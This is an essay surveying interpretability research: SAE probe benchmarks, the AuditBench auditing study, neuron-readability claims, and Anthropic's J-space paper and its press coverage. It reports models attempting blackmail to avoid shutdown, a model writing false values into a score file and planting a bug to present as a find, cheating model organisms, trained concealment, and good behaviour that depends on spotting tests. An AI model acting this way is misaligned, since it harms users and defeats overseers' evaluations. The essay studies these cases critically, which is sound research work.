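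A missing feature is harder to interpret than a visible one. Lindsey and colleagues found that in about half of the rhyming poems they examined, Haiku activated features for candidate rhyme words before starting the second line of a couplet, then wrote towards one of them. In the other half, Haiku may not have planned, or the transcoder may have had no feature for the planned word. The researchers could not tell which from the graphs.

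Researchers can mislabel features even when their methods find them. Addition is unusually easy to study because researchers can run every sum in a range and see exactly when a feature is active. Ameisen and colleagues still mislabelled some addition features when they relied on example texts alone, and they ask how much worse the errors must be among dozens of slightly different refusal features.

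Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026), a set of preliminary notes published in May, put a number on this problem. The researchers took ten groups of three to five features that looked alike by the usual descriptions. Within each group, suppressing just one of the features changed the model's answer to a given prompt. They asked the model Claude Opus 4.7 to rank the candidates and scored the position of the right one:

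$$\frac{\text{rank} - 1}{\text{number of candidates} - 1}$$

A perfect ranking scores 0 and random guessing averages 0.5. Given only the texts that most strongly activated each feature, Opus scored 0.457, barely better than guessing. Adding the later features that each candidate feeds into and the tokens it promotes improved the score to 0.355. Anthropic calls the problem "far from solved".

The same notes describe several features related to "desperation", which the researchers tested in a scenario where an AI assistant can avoid a shutdown by blackmailing someone. Claude Haiku 4.5 normally recognises the scenario as a test and refuses. Strengthening one of the features made it blackmail, but strengthening the others had no effect. An auditor who saw these features active could easily have raised an alarm about one that didn't influence the model's behaviour, or could have dismissed the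 one that did.

### Whether SAEs beat simpler tools

Pragmatists in the field point out that a method that explains little can still be useful if it does a practical job better than the alternatives. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested SAEs this way. They reasoned that if SAE features match the concepts a model uses, a probe built from a few of those features should learn faster and make fewer mistakes than a probe trained on raw activations, especially when the training data is poor.

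They collected 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a headline had made the front page or whether one sentence followed logically from another. For each task they picked the $k$ SAE features whose average activation differed most between the two classes,

$$\left|\,\text{mean}(z_i \mid \text{yes}) - \text{mean}(z_i \mid \text{no})\,\right|$$

and trained a logistic regression on those. The competition consisted of five standard methods trained on the raw activations, from plain logistic regression to a small neural network. Most of the experiments used the open model Gemma-2-9B, and the team repeated the main ones on Llama-3.1-8B.

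Training many SAE probes and reporting whichever does best on the test data can easily make a new method look good. Kantamneni and colleagues avoided this by imitating a practitioner who must choose a method before seeing the test data. For each task, they selected the method with the best score on separate validation data, once with SAE probes among the options and once without, and compared the two choices on the test data. With plenty of balanced data, they selected an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, which slightly lowered average test performance.

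SAE probes brought no meaningful average improvement at any setting in three tests under harder conditions, which should have favoured them. The team cut the training data to as few as two examples, made one class as rare as 5 per cent, and flipped up to half of the training labels at random. (Flipping labels also made the validation data unreliable, so in that test they compared one SAE probe directly with logistic regression.) SAE probes often did worse than logistic regression on eight further tasks where the test data differed from the training data, for instance by being in another language or having cartoon characters in place of historical figures.

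Readable features had one small benefit. In a task about spotting the phrase "living room", an AI model ranked eight features by their labels, placing "mentions of living rooms" first and "objects and materials related to scientific experiments" last. Keeping only the top feature raised the AUROC on the altered data by 0.024. Kantamneni and colleagues also tried SAEs for finding flaws in datasets and for combining evidence across several tokens. SAEs had looked promising for both, but simple methods did about as well once the team improved those methods.

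The study covers one kind of task on two fairly small models, so it does not show that SAEs are useless. It also cites earlier work in which SAE features helped remove bias from a classifier. An SAE might still turn up a property that nobody had thought of, while a probe needs someone to name the property in advance. Comparing probes cannot measure this possible advantage.

Neel Nanda, who co-wrote the paper, works on interpretability at Google DeepMind. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025), he announced that his team had moved over the previous year from "ambitious reverse-engineering" to the pragmatic approach.

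### Searching for a fault nobody has pointed out

To measure how well an investigator detects faults, researchers need models with faults that they know about but the investigator doesn't. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 such models by training the open model Llama 3.3 70B to play a fictional assistant called PRISM-4. Each model had one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, opposing AI regulation or having a secret geopolitical loyalty.

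To plant each behaviour, the team trained one set of models on sample chats in which the assistant showed the behaviour, and another on 40,000 documents about invented evaluations in which PRISM-4 had shown it. Many of the models disclosed the behaviour when asked, so the researchers trained them to conceal it, using either a weaker or a stronger method. Combining the two planting methods with the two concealment methods for each of the 14 behaviours produced 56 models.

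An AI agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, investigated each target. It could always chat with the target, and in most conditions it also had one extra tool. After 25,000 tokens of work it had to write ten guesses, and the run counted as a success if another AI model judged that any of them matched the planted behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues ran the agent 16 times for each combination of model and tool.

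Three of the tools work without access to the model's internals. In prefilling, the agent writes the beginning of the model's reply. In user sampling, which Marks and colleagues introduced in 2025, the model writes the user's next message instead of its own. In text completion, the model continues plain text with no chat format. Each may reveal something the model has learned to hide when it responds as the assistant. In the "scaffolded" versions, a helper model writes many varied prompts for the tool and returns all the results.

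| Extra tool | Uses the model's internals? | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None, chat only | No | 35.5% |
| Prefilling, user sampling or text completion | No | 34.5–35.0% |
| Scaffolded prefilling | No | 51.6% |
| Scaffolded user sampling | No | 53.2% |
| Scaffolded text completion | No | 58.0% |
| Transcripts from Petri, an automated tester | No | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | Yes | 22.3% |

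None of the tools that used the model's internals did as well as the three scaffolded tools. Sparse autoencoders gave little benefit on any type of target. The best internal tools were activation oracles, which describe activations in ordinary language, and steering with a vector made from prompts that tend to draw confessions. Each beat plain chat on 8 of the 14 behaviours.

The results depended heavily on how the model had learned the fault. The internal tools raised the agent's average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent on models that had learned it from documents and had the weaker concealment training, but the rate stayed at about 34 per cent on models that had learned it from sample chats. With the stronger concealment training, tools that had helped on easier targets often made the agent do worse. Scaffolded text completion, the best tool overall, reached 86.6 per cent on document-trained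 models with weak concealment, but lost most of its advantage on chat-trained models with strong concealment.

One possible reason is that training on documents leaves unusually clear traces. Sheshadri and colleagues cite work by Minder and colleagues in which simple interpretability techniques exposed the training data of some models trained this way. A tool that succeeds on such a model may have detected these traces, which a fault that arose in ordinary training might not leave. Nobody knows which of the planted faults a real one would resemble, so a single detection rate is hard to apply to a model that a company is about to release.

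The tools sometimes surfaced good evidence that the agent failed to use well, a problem Sheshadri and colleagues call the tool-to-agent gap. The agent might hardly use the tool, fail to pick out the relevant results from the noise, or see them and not form the right hypothesis. A stronger investigator might therefore get much more out of the same SAE. But showing that a feature exists for a hidden behaviour is still far from showing that an auditor would find it.

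The test was easier than a real audit in that the agent knew a behaviour had been planted and had ten guesses to identify it. Every model had a fault, so the success rates do not measure how often an auditor would report a fault in a sound model. A developer who wants to rely on an audit that found no fault would need to know at least the detection rate for the kind of fault in question.

The honesty steering result is a warning for anyone building a deception detector. The steering vector came from pairs of honest and dishonest responses, as a deception probe might, but giving the agent steered replies cut its success rate by more than a third. Steering the models along the difference between the two sets of responses did not make them reveal what they were hiding. The experiment did not test a probe, so one trained on the same pairs might still do better.

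Deception detectors are difficult to test because researchers need examples they can confidently label as deceptive. A false statement isn't enough, since the model may simply be mistaken. Researchers can instruct a model to lie or train it to keep a secret, as in AuditBench, which makes labelling easy. But a model that denies its habits while playing PRISM-4 may only be acting out a role, and its activations could differ from those of a model that misleads people for its own purposes. To label cases of the second kind, researchers would already need a reliable way to recognise them, which is what the detector was supposed to provide.

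### The case that neurons are readable after all

A much more hopeful view got a lot of attention in the autumn of 2026. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Nick Cammarata argues that the field misread its early evidence and that most neurons make sense without an SAE or a transcoder. Cammarata works at Goodfire, an interpretability company, and helped pioneer the study of individual neurons at OpenAI. He calls the essay "a working hypothesis", which is much more cautious than its title.

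The best-known example of a neuron that responds to seemingly unrelated things comes from the image model InceptionV1, where one neuron responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarised an article in MIT Technology Review, Cammarata now thinks the neuron responds to a V shape they share. He traces other odd combinations to the way neurons develop during training. One began by detecting the letters "iy", came to detect "diy" and then responded to "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw the neuron only after training might think these responses were unrelated.

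Cammarata also changed InceptionV1's design in ways that help deep layers learn, keeping its size and training data the same. The share of last-layer neurons that were easy to interpret rose from almost none to 99 to 100 per cent. He also reports a preliminary audit of the open language model Qwen3-32B. The audit treated the strongly positive and strongly negative ends of each neuron's range, its "poles", as separate units. Roughly 90 per cent of the poles had one main job, about 7 per cent had two related jobs, and 2 to 4 per cent were not yet understood. In 2023, a project he had started at OpenAI found only about 1.7 per cent of neurons interpretable.

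The 90 per cent figure depends on judgement, as Cammarata explains in a long note. A neuron that responds strongly to the Titanic also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines, so the count depends on how weak a response the auditor includes and what the auditor counts as one job. Cammarata does not think a single score is very important, and says he kept one because early reviewers felt "unanchored" without it. Readers who see the figure elsewhere are unlikely to see that note.

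Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, followed in November with more systematic tests by a Goodfire team that includes Cammarata, on the open model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. They report three main results:

- **Few neurons matter at a time.** Removing the weakest 92.2 per cent of neuron activations on each pass raised the model's prediction loss by 2.9 per cent.
- **Descriptions predict activity.** An AI judge with a short description of a neuron could tell passages that activate it from random text with 95 per cent accuracy.
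- **Descriptions can partly stand in for the neuron.** The team removed a neuron and replaced its strong activations with ones simulated from its description. This repaired 73 per cent of the damage that such a replacement could repair.

These findings make the hypothesis considerably stronger than the essay alone did, but they have limits. Bushnaq's warning about SAEs also applies to the 2.9 per cent, since a small rise in average loss can hide a real drop in ability, and a rare but dangerous behaviour would barely affect the average. The judge also had an easy task, because the comparison was with random text. A description that mentions Colorado will separate passages about Colorado from almost anything, but separating them from passages about Utah would be harder. Tigges and colleagues themselves write that some neurons "are genuinely polysemantic", meaning that they have several unrelated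 functions.

The reception was mixed. *Media Monitor* reports that one researcher called the essay a major moment in scientific history, while Chris Potts of Stanford said it was little more than a hunch and made none of the underlying problems easier. Nanda found the work interesting but didn't think it significantly changed the overall picture. Cammarata acknowledged that some people had taken his claims too far, and that it is still unclear how much combinations of neurons matter. Money is also at stake, as The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye* reports that OpenAI held talks with Goodfire about an acquisition or partnership, and that Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, took a particular interest in Cammarata's work.

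The sharpest criticism came from Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that works on the theory of AI safety. He wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01 per cent of the inner workings of the best models, and that the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture. His figure and Cammarata's 90 per cent measure different things. Cammarata counted neurons that have one main job, while Hilton estimated how much of the whole computation anyone can explain. Researchers could know what most neurons do and still not understand what the model computes with them. There is no agreed way to calculate Hilton's number, so it is best taken as a strong opinion about how much work is left.

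In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, testingthewaters (2026) praises the Goodfire work and expects at least some of it to carry over to other models, but notes that nobody outside the big AI companies can tell whether the techniques work on models whose designs are secret. The reply's author also points out that people took up this research because models do unexpected and sometimes harmful things in unfamiliar situations. Tigges and colleagues' main figures show how well a description fits a neuron on the text they tested. But an auditor would want to know whether a collection of such descriptions leads to a hidden behaviour more often than a few hundred well-chosen prompts do, and in AuditBench the prompts did better.

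## How the press reported a 2026 paper on Claude's inner workings

On 6 July 2026 Anthropic published *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026), a long paper about its Claude models, along with a company post, a video and messages on X. Gurnee and colleagues reported that a small set of patterns inside the models supports both step-by-step reasoning and answers about what the model is "thinking". They compared these patterns to global workspace theory, an account of conscious thought from neuroscience, and explained in detail where the comparison fails. By the next morning a Chinese outlet had run a headline claiming that Claude had "grown" consciousness. Each stage between the experiments and that headline is public, so the wordings can be compared directly.

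### The Jacobian lens

After a language model's last layer, a fixed matrix $W_U$ turns the activations into a score for every possible next token. The activations in the middle layers are harder to read. An older technique, the logit lens, applies $W_U$ to them anyway, as if the remaining layers did nothing. This works fairly well near the end of the model and poorly in earlier layers, which represent concepts in a different form.

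The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, first estimates what the remaining layers would do. Take the activation $h_{\ell,t}$ at layer $\ell$ and position $t$. Gurnee and colleagues calculated how a tiny change to it would shift the final-layer activations at the same position and at all later ones. Mathematicians call a table of such effects a Jacobian. The team averaged these tables over positions and over 1,000 prompts resembling the model's training text:

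$$J_\ell = \underset{p,\;t,\;u \ge t}{\text{mean}}\;\frac{\partial f_u}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}$$

Here $p$ stands for the prompt and $f_u$ for the final-layer activation at position $u$. On a single prompt, a pattern might promote a word for reasons peculiar to that text. The average keeps the pattern's general tendency to make the model say the word, either now or later on. To read a new activation, the researchers multiply it by this average and then decode it as usual:

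$$\text{lens}(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}\big(W_U\,\text{norm}(J_\ell\, h_\ell)\big)$$

The result is a ranking of the whole vocabulary, and people look at the top few words. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to copy a sentence about a painting while silently working out 3² − 2. As the model copied the word "crookedly", the top words changed from "arithmetic" to "nine" to "seven" over successive layers, although the copied text contained no numbers.

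Each token in the vocabulary has its own direction in the activations, which the team calls a J-lens vector. The J-space consists of the activations that one can build from a small number of these vectors, usually no more than 25. It accounts for at most a tenth of the variation in the model's activations. The name is easily misread as meaning a separate place in the model. Au's column in Hong Kong's The Standard, *Inside AIs mind Anthropic decodes J space*, told readers that Claude has "a small thinking room inside it". *J-Space* (2026), an explainer on the website Hugging Face, points out that the J-space is not "a hidden room somewhere inside the network", since its directions are in the same activations that hold everything else.

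### Swapping and removing concepts

A word near the top of the list might still have no effect on the answer. To find out, the researchers exchanged one concept for another. If $V$ holds the J-lens vectors for two words, the swap is

$$c = V^{\dagger} h, \qquad h' = h + V\big(\sigma(c) - c\big)$$

Here $c$ records how much of each word's pattern the activation contains, and $\sigma$ exchanges the two amounts. The rest of the activation stays the same. The three best-known examples each came with a wider test:

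| Swap | Effect in the example | Result in the wider test |
|---|---|---|
| Soccer to rugby | Asked which sport it had thought of, the model names rugby | The new word reached the model's top five answers in 88% of trials |
| Spider to ant | The animal that spins webs has 6 legs instead of 8 | The matching answer came first in 70% of trials (54% in the smaller Haiku 4.5) |
| France to China | The capital becomes Beijing, the language Chinese and the continent Asia | The matching answer came first in 76 of 192 trials, or 101 with a swap of double strength |

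The spider result is the most informative because it is good evidence that the model used a concept as an intermediate step. "Spider" appears in neither the question nor the answer, and swapping the concept took effect earlier in the network than directly swapping the answers did. A link between the J-lens and what the model reports is less informative, because the J-lens is built from effects on the model's output and we should expect some link.

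The France result is weaker than the example suggests. The test covered countries, months, animals and number words, with four questions about each, and an ordinary swap failed more often than it succeeded. Swaps worked best for countries and badly for number words. Gurnee and colleagues found that most failures occurred when the original concept was only faintly present in the J-lens. The model may handle small numbers some other way, or the lens may have the wrong vectors for them.

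The swaps had no effect on some tasks. When the team changed "Spanish" to "French" while the model worked with a Spanish passage, it said the language was French and named Victor Hugo as a famous author who wrote in it. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote good Spanish.

The team also suppressed the J-space more broadly by removing the ten most active J-lens vectors at every position across a range of layers, sparing those for words the model was about to say. Sonnet 4.5 could still classify sentiment and answer multiple-choice questions about as well as before. At the heaviest setting, its score on two-step questions fell almost to zero, and it became worse than an intact Haiku 4.5 at summaries, translation and trivia. Its performance on mathematics problems dropped much less when it could write out its steps.

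### The safety examples

One test used a blackmail scenario from Anthropic's earlier research. An AI assistant reads a company's email and learns that an executive is having an affair and plans to switch the assistant off that day. As Sonnet 4.5 read the messages, the J-lens listed "leverage" and "blackmail", then "threat" and "survival". It also listed "fake" and "fictional" early in the prompt, before the model wrote anything.

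The researchers ran six versions of the scenario 30 times each. Sonnet 4.5 never attempted blackmail, and in 71 per cent of runs it wrote in its reasoning that the situation was a test. After the researchers removed the J-lens vectors for 28 words and word fragments such as "fake", "scenario" and "simulation", the model called the situation a test in 3 per cent of runs and attempted blackmail in 13 of 180. In most of the other runs it still refused and argued that blackmail was wrong whatever its circumstances.

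Thirteen runs from six prompts are too few to give a precise rate. The removed words also included "sham" and the fragment "fals", so removing them could have affected the model's honesty in general as well as its ability to spot a test. Still, the change from none to 13 supports the researchers' conclusion that recognising the test was one cause of the good behaviour.

Other examples came from the audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. When asked to improve a system's performance score, the model edited the file that held the score, and "manipulation" appeared in the J-lens as it typed the false values. In another case, the model failed to find a bug in some code and decided to insert one and present it as a discovery. "Panic" appeared in the J-lens as the model changed course, followed by "fake".

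The team also examined two model organisms. One had learned to cheat on programming tasks. The words "fake", "secretly" and "fraud" ranked high in its readouts as it began to answer ordinary coding requests, while such words were almost absent from a normal model's readouts. The other had a hidden aim of pleasing the automated graders used in training. "Reward" and "bias" appeared in its readouts even when someone asked it to multiply 17 by 23, but never in the comparison model's.

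These contrasts are striking, but the researchers knew what each model was hiding and which words to count. It is also unclear what the words meant in the first organism. Its training began with documents that described ways of cheating, and the suspicious words already appeared after this stage, before the model had practised cheating on any task. They might reflect a plan to deceive or just the documents. The AuditBench paper had raised a similar worry, that models trained on documents carry unusually clear traces of them.

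The meaning of "fake" depends heavily on the reader's interpretation. In the blackmail scenario, the researchers took it as a sign that the model had recognised a test. When an auditor gave Opus 4.5 invented search results, they took it as a sign that the model had spotted a trick, and in the case of the planted bug, as a sign of the model's own dishonesty. Each interpretation fits its transcript, but an automatic monitor that searched for "fake" would flag a model that had noticed a fraud as well as one that was committing it.

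### What the researchers did not claim

Gurnee and colleagues put several limits in their introduction and others in a long section near the end:

- The J-lens captures the workspace "only approximately and incompletely". Some readouts make no sense to anyone, and the team has not measured how many.
- It can name only concepts that have a single token. "Prompt injection" shows up as two separate words, and some ideas may not show up clearly at all. Nor does a list of words show how they fit together.
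- The models share many functions of the brain's supposed workspace and only some of its structure. A transformer, the design behind these models, has no obvious set of separate specialist processors. It also has no loops that send signals back through the same circuits within a single pass.
- The researchers take no position on subjective experience. They write about "access consciousness", which means that information is available for reasoning and report, whether or not it feels like anything to have it.
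- They decline to claim that watching the J-space is enough to catch a misaligned model. Well-practised behaviour can bypass it, as the Spanish writing did, and well-practised misbehaviour might do the same.

The phrase "Form a Global Workspace in Language Models" in the paper's title reads as a settled fact about language models in general, although the main experiments used a few versions of Claude.

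### The company's version

Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), the post that accompanied the paper, kept most of these limits. Its opening section includes the sentence "None of this tells us whether Claude is conscious in the way people are". A later section explains the difference between access consciousness and felt experience, and another passage compares the J-space with the brain point by point. Near the end, the post describes the lens as an imperfect method that can identify only single-token concepts.

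The post explains that automatic processing skips the J-space, but it leaves out the last limit on the paper's list, that a practised fault might skip it too. This was the paper's most important caveat for anyone deciding how far to trust the method as a safeguard. The post calls the J-lens "an imperfect tool" and expresses optimism that it will catch problems other monitoring misses.

The post also omits success rates. Its France example uses four questions, all of which the model answered as if they were about China, and it concludes that the answers must draw on one shared representation. It does not mention that the same kind of swap failed in 116 of 192 trials. The post also says that if you ask Claude what it is thinking about, "it will tell you what's in the J-space". In the experiment behind this claim, the researchers planted a concept and asked the model to name it. The model did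 so in a majority of trials, and in one version of the test the rate was 54 per cent.

In one place the post claims more than the paper supports. It states that researchers can now distinguish "decisions Claude has made deliberately and those that happened automatically". The researchers can test this for a particular task by intervening on the J-space, but they write in the paper that they cannot predict whether an arbitrary computation will use the J-space, and that the line between flexible and automatic is unclear for many tasks of practical interest.

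The company's post also describes Claude in mental terms. According to the post, the findings changed the company's understanding of "how Claude's mind works", a word in the J-space is "on its mind", and the J-lens is a way "to see what Claude is thinking but not saying". A company that wanted to discourage talk of machine consciousness would have chosen other words. The post does have a careful section on consciousness, but it comes much later.

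### Headlines, columns and corrections

The headline of Tom's Guide's *'We can find what Claude is thinking, but not telling us'*, published on 7 July, closely follows that last phrase from the post. It adds that the AI "has created its own brain space", and the article opens by asking whether AI has consciousness. Anthropic had written that the J-space emerged in training without anyone designing it, and it was easy to go from that to the word "brain". A French technology site made the same comparison in *L'IA Claude d'Anthropic a spontanément développé une structure semblable à un cerveau* (Anthropic's AI Claude spontaneously developed a structure like a brain). Tahir (2026) was somewhat more cautious, putting "mind" in quotation marks in *Anthropic study reveals the hidden 'mind' of Claude AI*.

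The boldest headline was 智东西's *刚刚，Anthropic发现Claude“长出”意识！谷歌DeepMind科学家点赞* (2026), which said in Chinese that Anthropic had just found Claude had "grown" consciousness, and that a Google DeepMind scientist approved. The article also mistakenly identified the J-space as the lower level where most of the model's computation runs automatically, which is the reverse of the finding. A few lines later, it correctly described the J-space as essential for multi-step reasoning.

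Boykey Sidley's (2026) article in *Crossed Wires*, published in South Africa's Daily Maverick on 12 July, had the headline "AI and consciousness — a ghost in the machine finally emerges", with the phrase "a chilling look at AI intent" in the line below. The page's browser tab shows a milder title, "J-space — a window into machine thinking", so the outlet had less dramatic wording available for the headline.

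Other journalists acknowledged the limits of the findings. Axios' headline, *Anthropic says Claude has carved out its own space to ponder* (2026), makes Claude sound like a person, but the article's second paragraph states that Anthropic "hasn't shown that Claude feels or experiences anything". Martindale (2026), in *Anthropic says it can read Claude's 'thoughts'*, attributed the claim to the company and put the doubtful word in quotation marks.

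On the evening the paper was published, Gizmodo ran a warning titled *Anthropic Releases Paper About Claude's Mental 'Workspace.' Don't Read It Uncritically* (Pearl, 2026). Pearl quoted the company's caveat about experience but thought the company was "stacking the deck" for less attentive readers. He objected to a message on X about Claude reasoning "in its head" and to the video narrator's remark that the model "even thought about its own thinking". He admitted that the science was beyond his expertise. His point about the wording stands, but one of his comparisons fails. He suggested that telling a model to do mental arithmetic is like telling it to hop on one foot, which would also affect its internal processing without giving it feet. But in the arithmetic test, the researchers found the intermediate number followed by the answer.

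A month later, IBM published *What Anthropic's J-space research means for the future of AI*, in which Bergmann (2026) wrote that people on both sides had often misread Anthropic as claiming that its models are conscious. He correctly explained that the actual claim was that some patterns are "analogous to" one prominent model of conscious thought. Yet the line under his headline says the research lets people understand when they can trust language models, a claim Gurnee and colleagues had declined to make. Bergmann also writes that until now nobody could make sense of a model's intermediate layers except close to the end of the model. Gurnee and colleagues found that the older logit lens recovers much of the same structure, though less reliably.

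Even a critical article could add a claim that wasn't in Anthropic's post. Atlantico's 2026 headline *IA : Anthropic annonce que Claude pense de manière autonome même sans prompt* means that Anthropic announces Claude thinks independently even without a prompt, and Atlantico then promises readers the truth of the matter. In the experiments described above, the model was always responding to text that somebody had given it.

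The main claims changed as follows:

| Claim | Paper | Company post | Headline or line below it | Coverage that kept the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The lens reads the model's thoughts | Approximate and incomplete, and limited to single tokens | "to see what Claude is thinking but not saying", with the limits near the end | Tom's Guide: "We can find what Claude is thinking" | Bergmann: the J-space is a "mathematical approximation" of working memory |
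| Claude resembles a brain | Many shared functions, some shared structure | "reminiscent of our own minds", with a list of differences | Tom's Guide: "its own brain space" | Bergmann: "analogous to" one model of conscious thought |
| Claude has experiences | No position | The experiments do not show this | Boykey Sidley: "a ghost in the machine finally emerges" | Axios states it was not shown, and Pearl quotes the company's caveat |
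| One swap redirects many answers | 76 of 192 trials | All four answers about France changed | Not mentioned | *J-Space* gives the 76 of 192 |
| The lens can keep models safe | Useful for monitoring, but not shown to be sufficient | "imperfect tool", with optimism about catching problems | Bergmann: "when we can trust them" | *J-Space*: the lens can miss whatever the model is not ready to put into words |

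The press reported the limit on experience best, probably because it drew the most argument. It covered the success rates less well, though the Hugging Face explainer did include them. The explainer's writer had also rerun the lens on a small open Gemma model, where "spiders" rose to the top of the list in the middle layers, as in Claude.

### What outside experts made of it

Anthropic invited comments from outside researchers and published them with the paper. The most enthusiastic came from two neuroscientists who helped develop the theory behind the paper. Dehaene and Naccache (2026), in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, call the finding "a landmark in consciousness research". On their theory, being conscious of information just means that the information has entered the workspace, so they see no further mystery about felt experience. They write that Claude has many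 of the ingredients that point to "some degree of consciousness in a machine", if consciousness depends only on how a system works. The headlines about consciousness went beyond the paper, but they had some support from these two leading scientists.

The same two scientists list large differences between Claude and people. Claude has no body that could feel pleasure or pain, it has no lasting memory of events, and its processing only reacts to input. In people, information enters the workspace in a sudden, all-or-nothing way called ignition, and the scientists thought the evidence for this in Claude was incomplete. They had exchanged drafts with Anthropic's Jack Lindsey, whose team added experiments in response. In one, the team gave the model a blend of two country names, and its middle layers settled sharply on one or the other. The exchange improved the paper, but it also made the commentators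 partly collaborators, and they were judging a result that favours their own theory.

The full collection, Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues' *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), includes a more reserved assessment by Patrick Butlin, Derek Shiller, Dillon Plunkett and Robert Long, who study whether AI systems could be conscious. They split the global workspace claim into three of increasing strength. They find strong evidence for the weakest, that some of the model's representations are available for reasoning and report. They see signs of the second, that these representations form a single connected stream, but are not convinced. The strongest is that the stream works as global workspace theory describes, by linking separate specialist modules, and the paper does not show such modules.

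Butlin and colleagues also question one of the main arguments for a workspace. The researchers had found that J-lens vectors influence an unusually large part of the network, as one would expect of a hub that broadcasts information. But the lens selects vectors for their effect on the model's output, so it would tend to pick influential ones whether or not they belong to a common hub. This objection does not affect the spider experiment, but it makes the claim that Claude has a global workspace less secure than the claim that Claude uses concepts it does not mention. Au had asked in the column whether Claude has something like a workspace and concluded that "the answer looks like a yes".

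Butlin and his co-authors consider the results the most significant evidence of consciousness in language models that mechanistic interpretability has produced, but they remain very uncertain whether such models feel anything.

The third commentary came from Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind. According to 智东西, he called the paper extremely valuable, found strong evidence in it for some kind of "cognitive space", and reproduced all of its core conclusions on the open model Qwen3.6-27B. Anthropic describes the same work as a replication of "some of our findings". Either way, a result that holds in another company's model is less likely to be a quirk of Claude, which gives some support to the general wording of the paper's title.

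The sharpest critics questioned Anthropic's motives and presentation. Pearl doubted that humanity had invented a new form of consciousness "just in time for an IPO", a reference to the company's planned public share sale. Atlantico criticized how the company had staged its comparisons with neuroscience. Anthropic does benefit when people find its models fascinating, and it chose the words "mind" and "thoughts" itself. But we can't tell much about whether the experiments are sound from a commercial motive, and the company published its code so that others could check. The criticism is strongest against the video and the posts on X, where the vivid phrases appear without the pages of qualification.

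### The result that the consciousness debate left behind

In the blackmail experiment, Sonnet 4.5 had a perfect record in 180 runs before the researchers intervened. A developer could reasonably have cited this as evidence of good behaviour, but part of that record depended on the model recognising the test. Nobody knows how many other good test results depend on the same thing, which matters when a company decides whether to release a model.

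Anthropic disclosed this in its post, where it made the blackmail scenario the first safety example and introduced the result with the word "concerningly". But it wrote only that the model threatened blackmail "some of the time", which could mean 7 per cent or 70 per cent, and left out that the model usually still refused on ethical grounds. Readers could therefore overestimate or underestimate the risk.

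The headlines leave out the result. They are about minds, thoughts, brains and consciousness, and none mentions blackmail or testing. Some readers will have found the experiment in the articles themselves, but Pearl's article, which is about how to read the paper critically, never mentions it. He was sceptical only about consciousness, a question the researchers had said they were not answering.

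The consciousness angle may have brought the paper far more readers, and so made more people aware of the blackmail result, though the coverage does not show whether it did. Readers can do little with the suggestion that Claude may have a hidden mind except wonder about it. But the finding that a model behaved worse once it stopped recognising a test gives them a reason to ask, the next time a company reports a clean test result, whether the model knew it was being tested.

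## How caveats get lost and why explanations persuade

Coverage of the J-space paper repeated the vivid examples but left out most of the success rates. One case can't show how often this happens or whether it changes what readers believe. Researchers have studied two steps that could lead from a limited finding to false confidence. First, people or AI models may drop a qualifier when they rewrite a text. Second, readers may conclude more than the remaining words support. Most of the evidence on the first step comes from health news and from AI-written versions of medical and other scientific findings. Evidence on the second comes from psychology and from experiments with fairly simple prediction software. Almost none of the evidence on either step is about interpretability research.

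### Exaggeration in health press releases

In *The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases*, Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues (2014) checked where overstatement in science news, often blamed on journalists, began. They collected 462 press releases that 20 leading British universities issued in 2011, the papers behind them and 668 news stories. They looked for advice more direct than the paper's, stronger causal claims from research that had found only a correlation, and conclusions about people from work on animals, cells or simulations. They ranked causal wording by strength, placing "might increase" above "associated with" and below "increases".

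| Kind of exaggeration | Press releases that had it | News that had it when the press release did | News that had it when the press release did not | Odds ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice | 40% | 58% | 17% | 6.5 (3.5–12) |
| Cause from correlation | 33% | 81% | 18% | 20 (7.6–51) |
| Animals or cells to people | 36% | 86% | 10% | 56 (15–211) |

The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. For causal claims, the ratio of the two odds is

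$$\frac{0.81/0.19}{0.18/0.82} \approx 19$$

or 20 before rounding. This does not mean that exaggeration was 20 times as likely in the news when the press release contained it. It was about four and a half times as likely (81 per cent against 18). The intervals are wide partly because the samples were small. Only 48 of the press releases about animals or cells led to any news stories.

Even a correlation this strong does not establish the cause. A press officer and a journalist might independently draw the same unsupported conclusion about humans from a study of a promising drug in mice, which would produce the same correlation even if the journalist had never opened the press release. Sumner and colleagues think press releases probably do matter, because other research identifies them as the main source of science news and because of the quotes and facts in the stories they collected. But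 their study could not show what the same journalists would have written from a more careful press release.

They also took each paper's own wording as the baseline, without judging whether the evidence justified it. A press release that repeats a paper's overstated claim therefore counts as accurate. This would be a serious problem in a similar count for interpretability, because Joshi and colleagues rated many of the papers' claims as stronger than the methods behind them.

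Exaggerated press releases did not clearly get more coverage. Of those with exaggerated causal claims, 57 per cent led to at least one news story, compared with 50 per cent of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Scientists usually approve press releases about their work, so Sumner and colleagues assign scientists much of the responsibility for the exaggeration. *Causal overstatements reduced in press releases following academic study of health news* (Bratton, Adams and colleagues, 2020) reports a later fall in one kind of exaggeration, so the practice may be changing.

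An AI company's post about its own research serves much the same purpose as a university press release, but the company also sells the model. This could make exaggeration more tempting, though nobody knows whether the British percentages would hold for AI companies.

### What language models do to a claim

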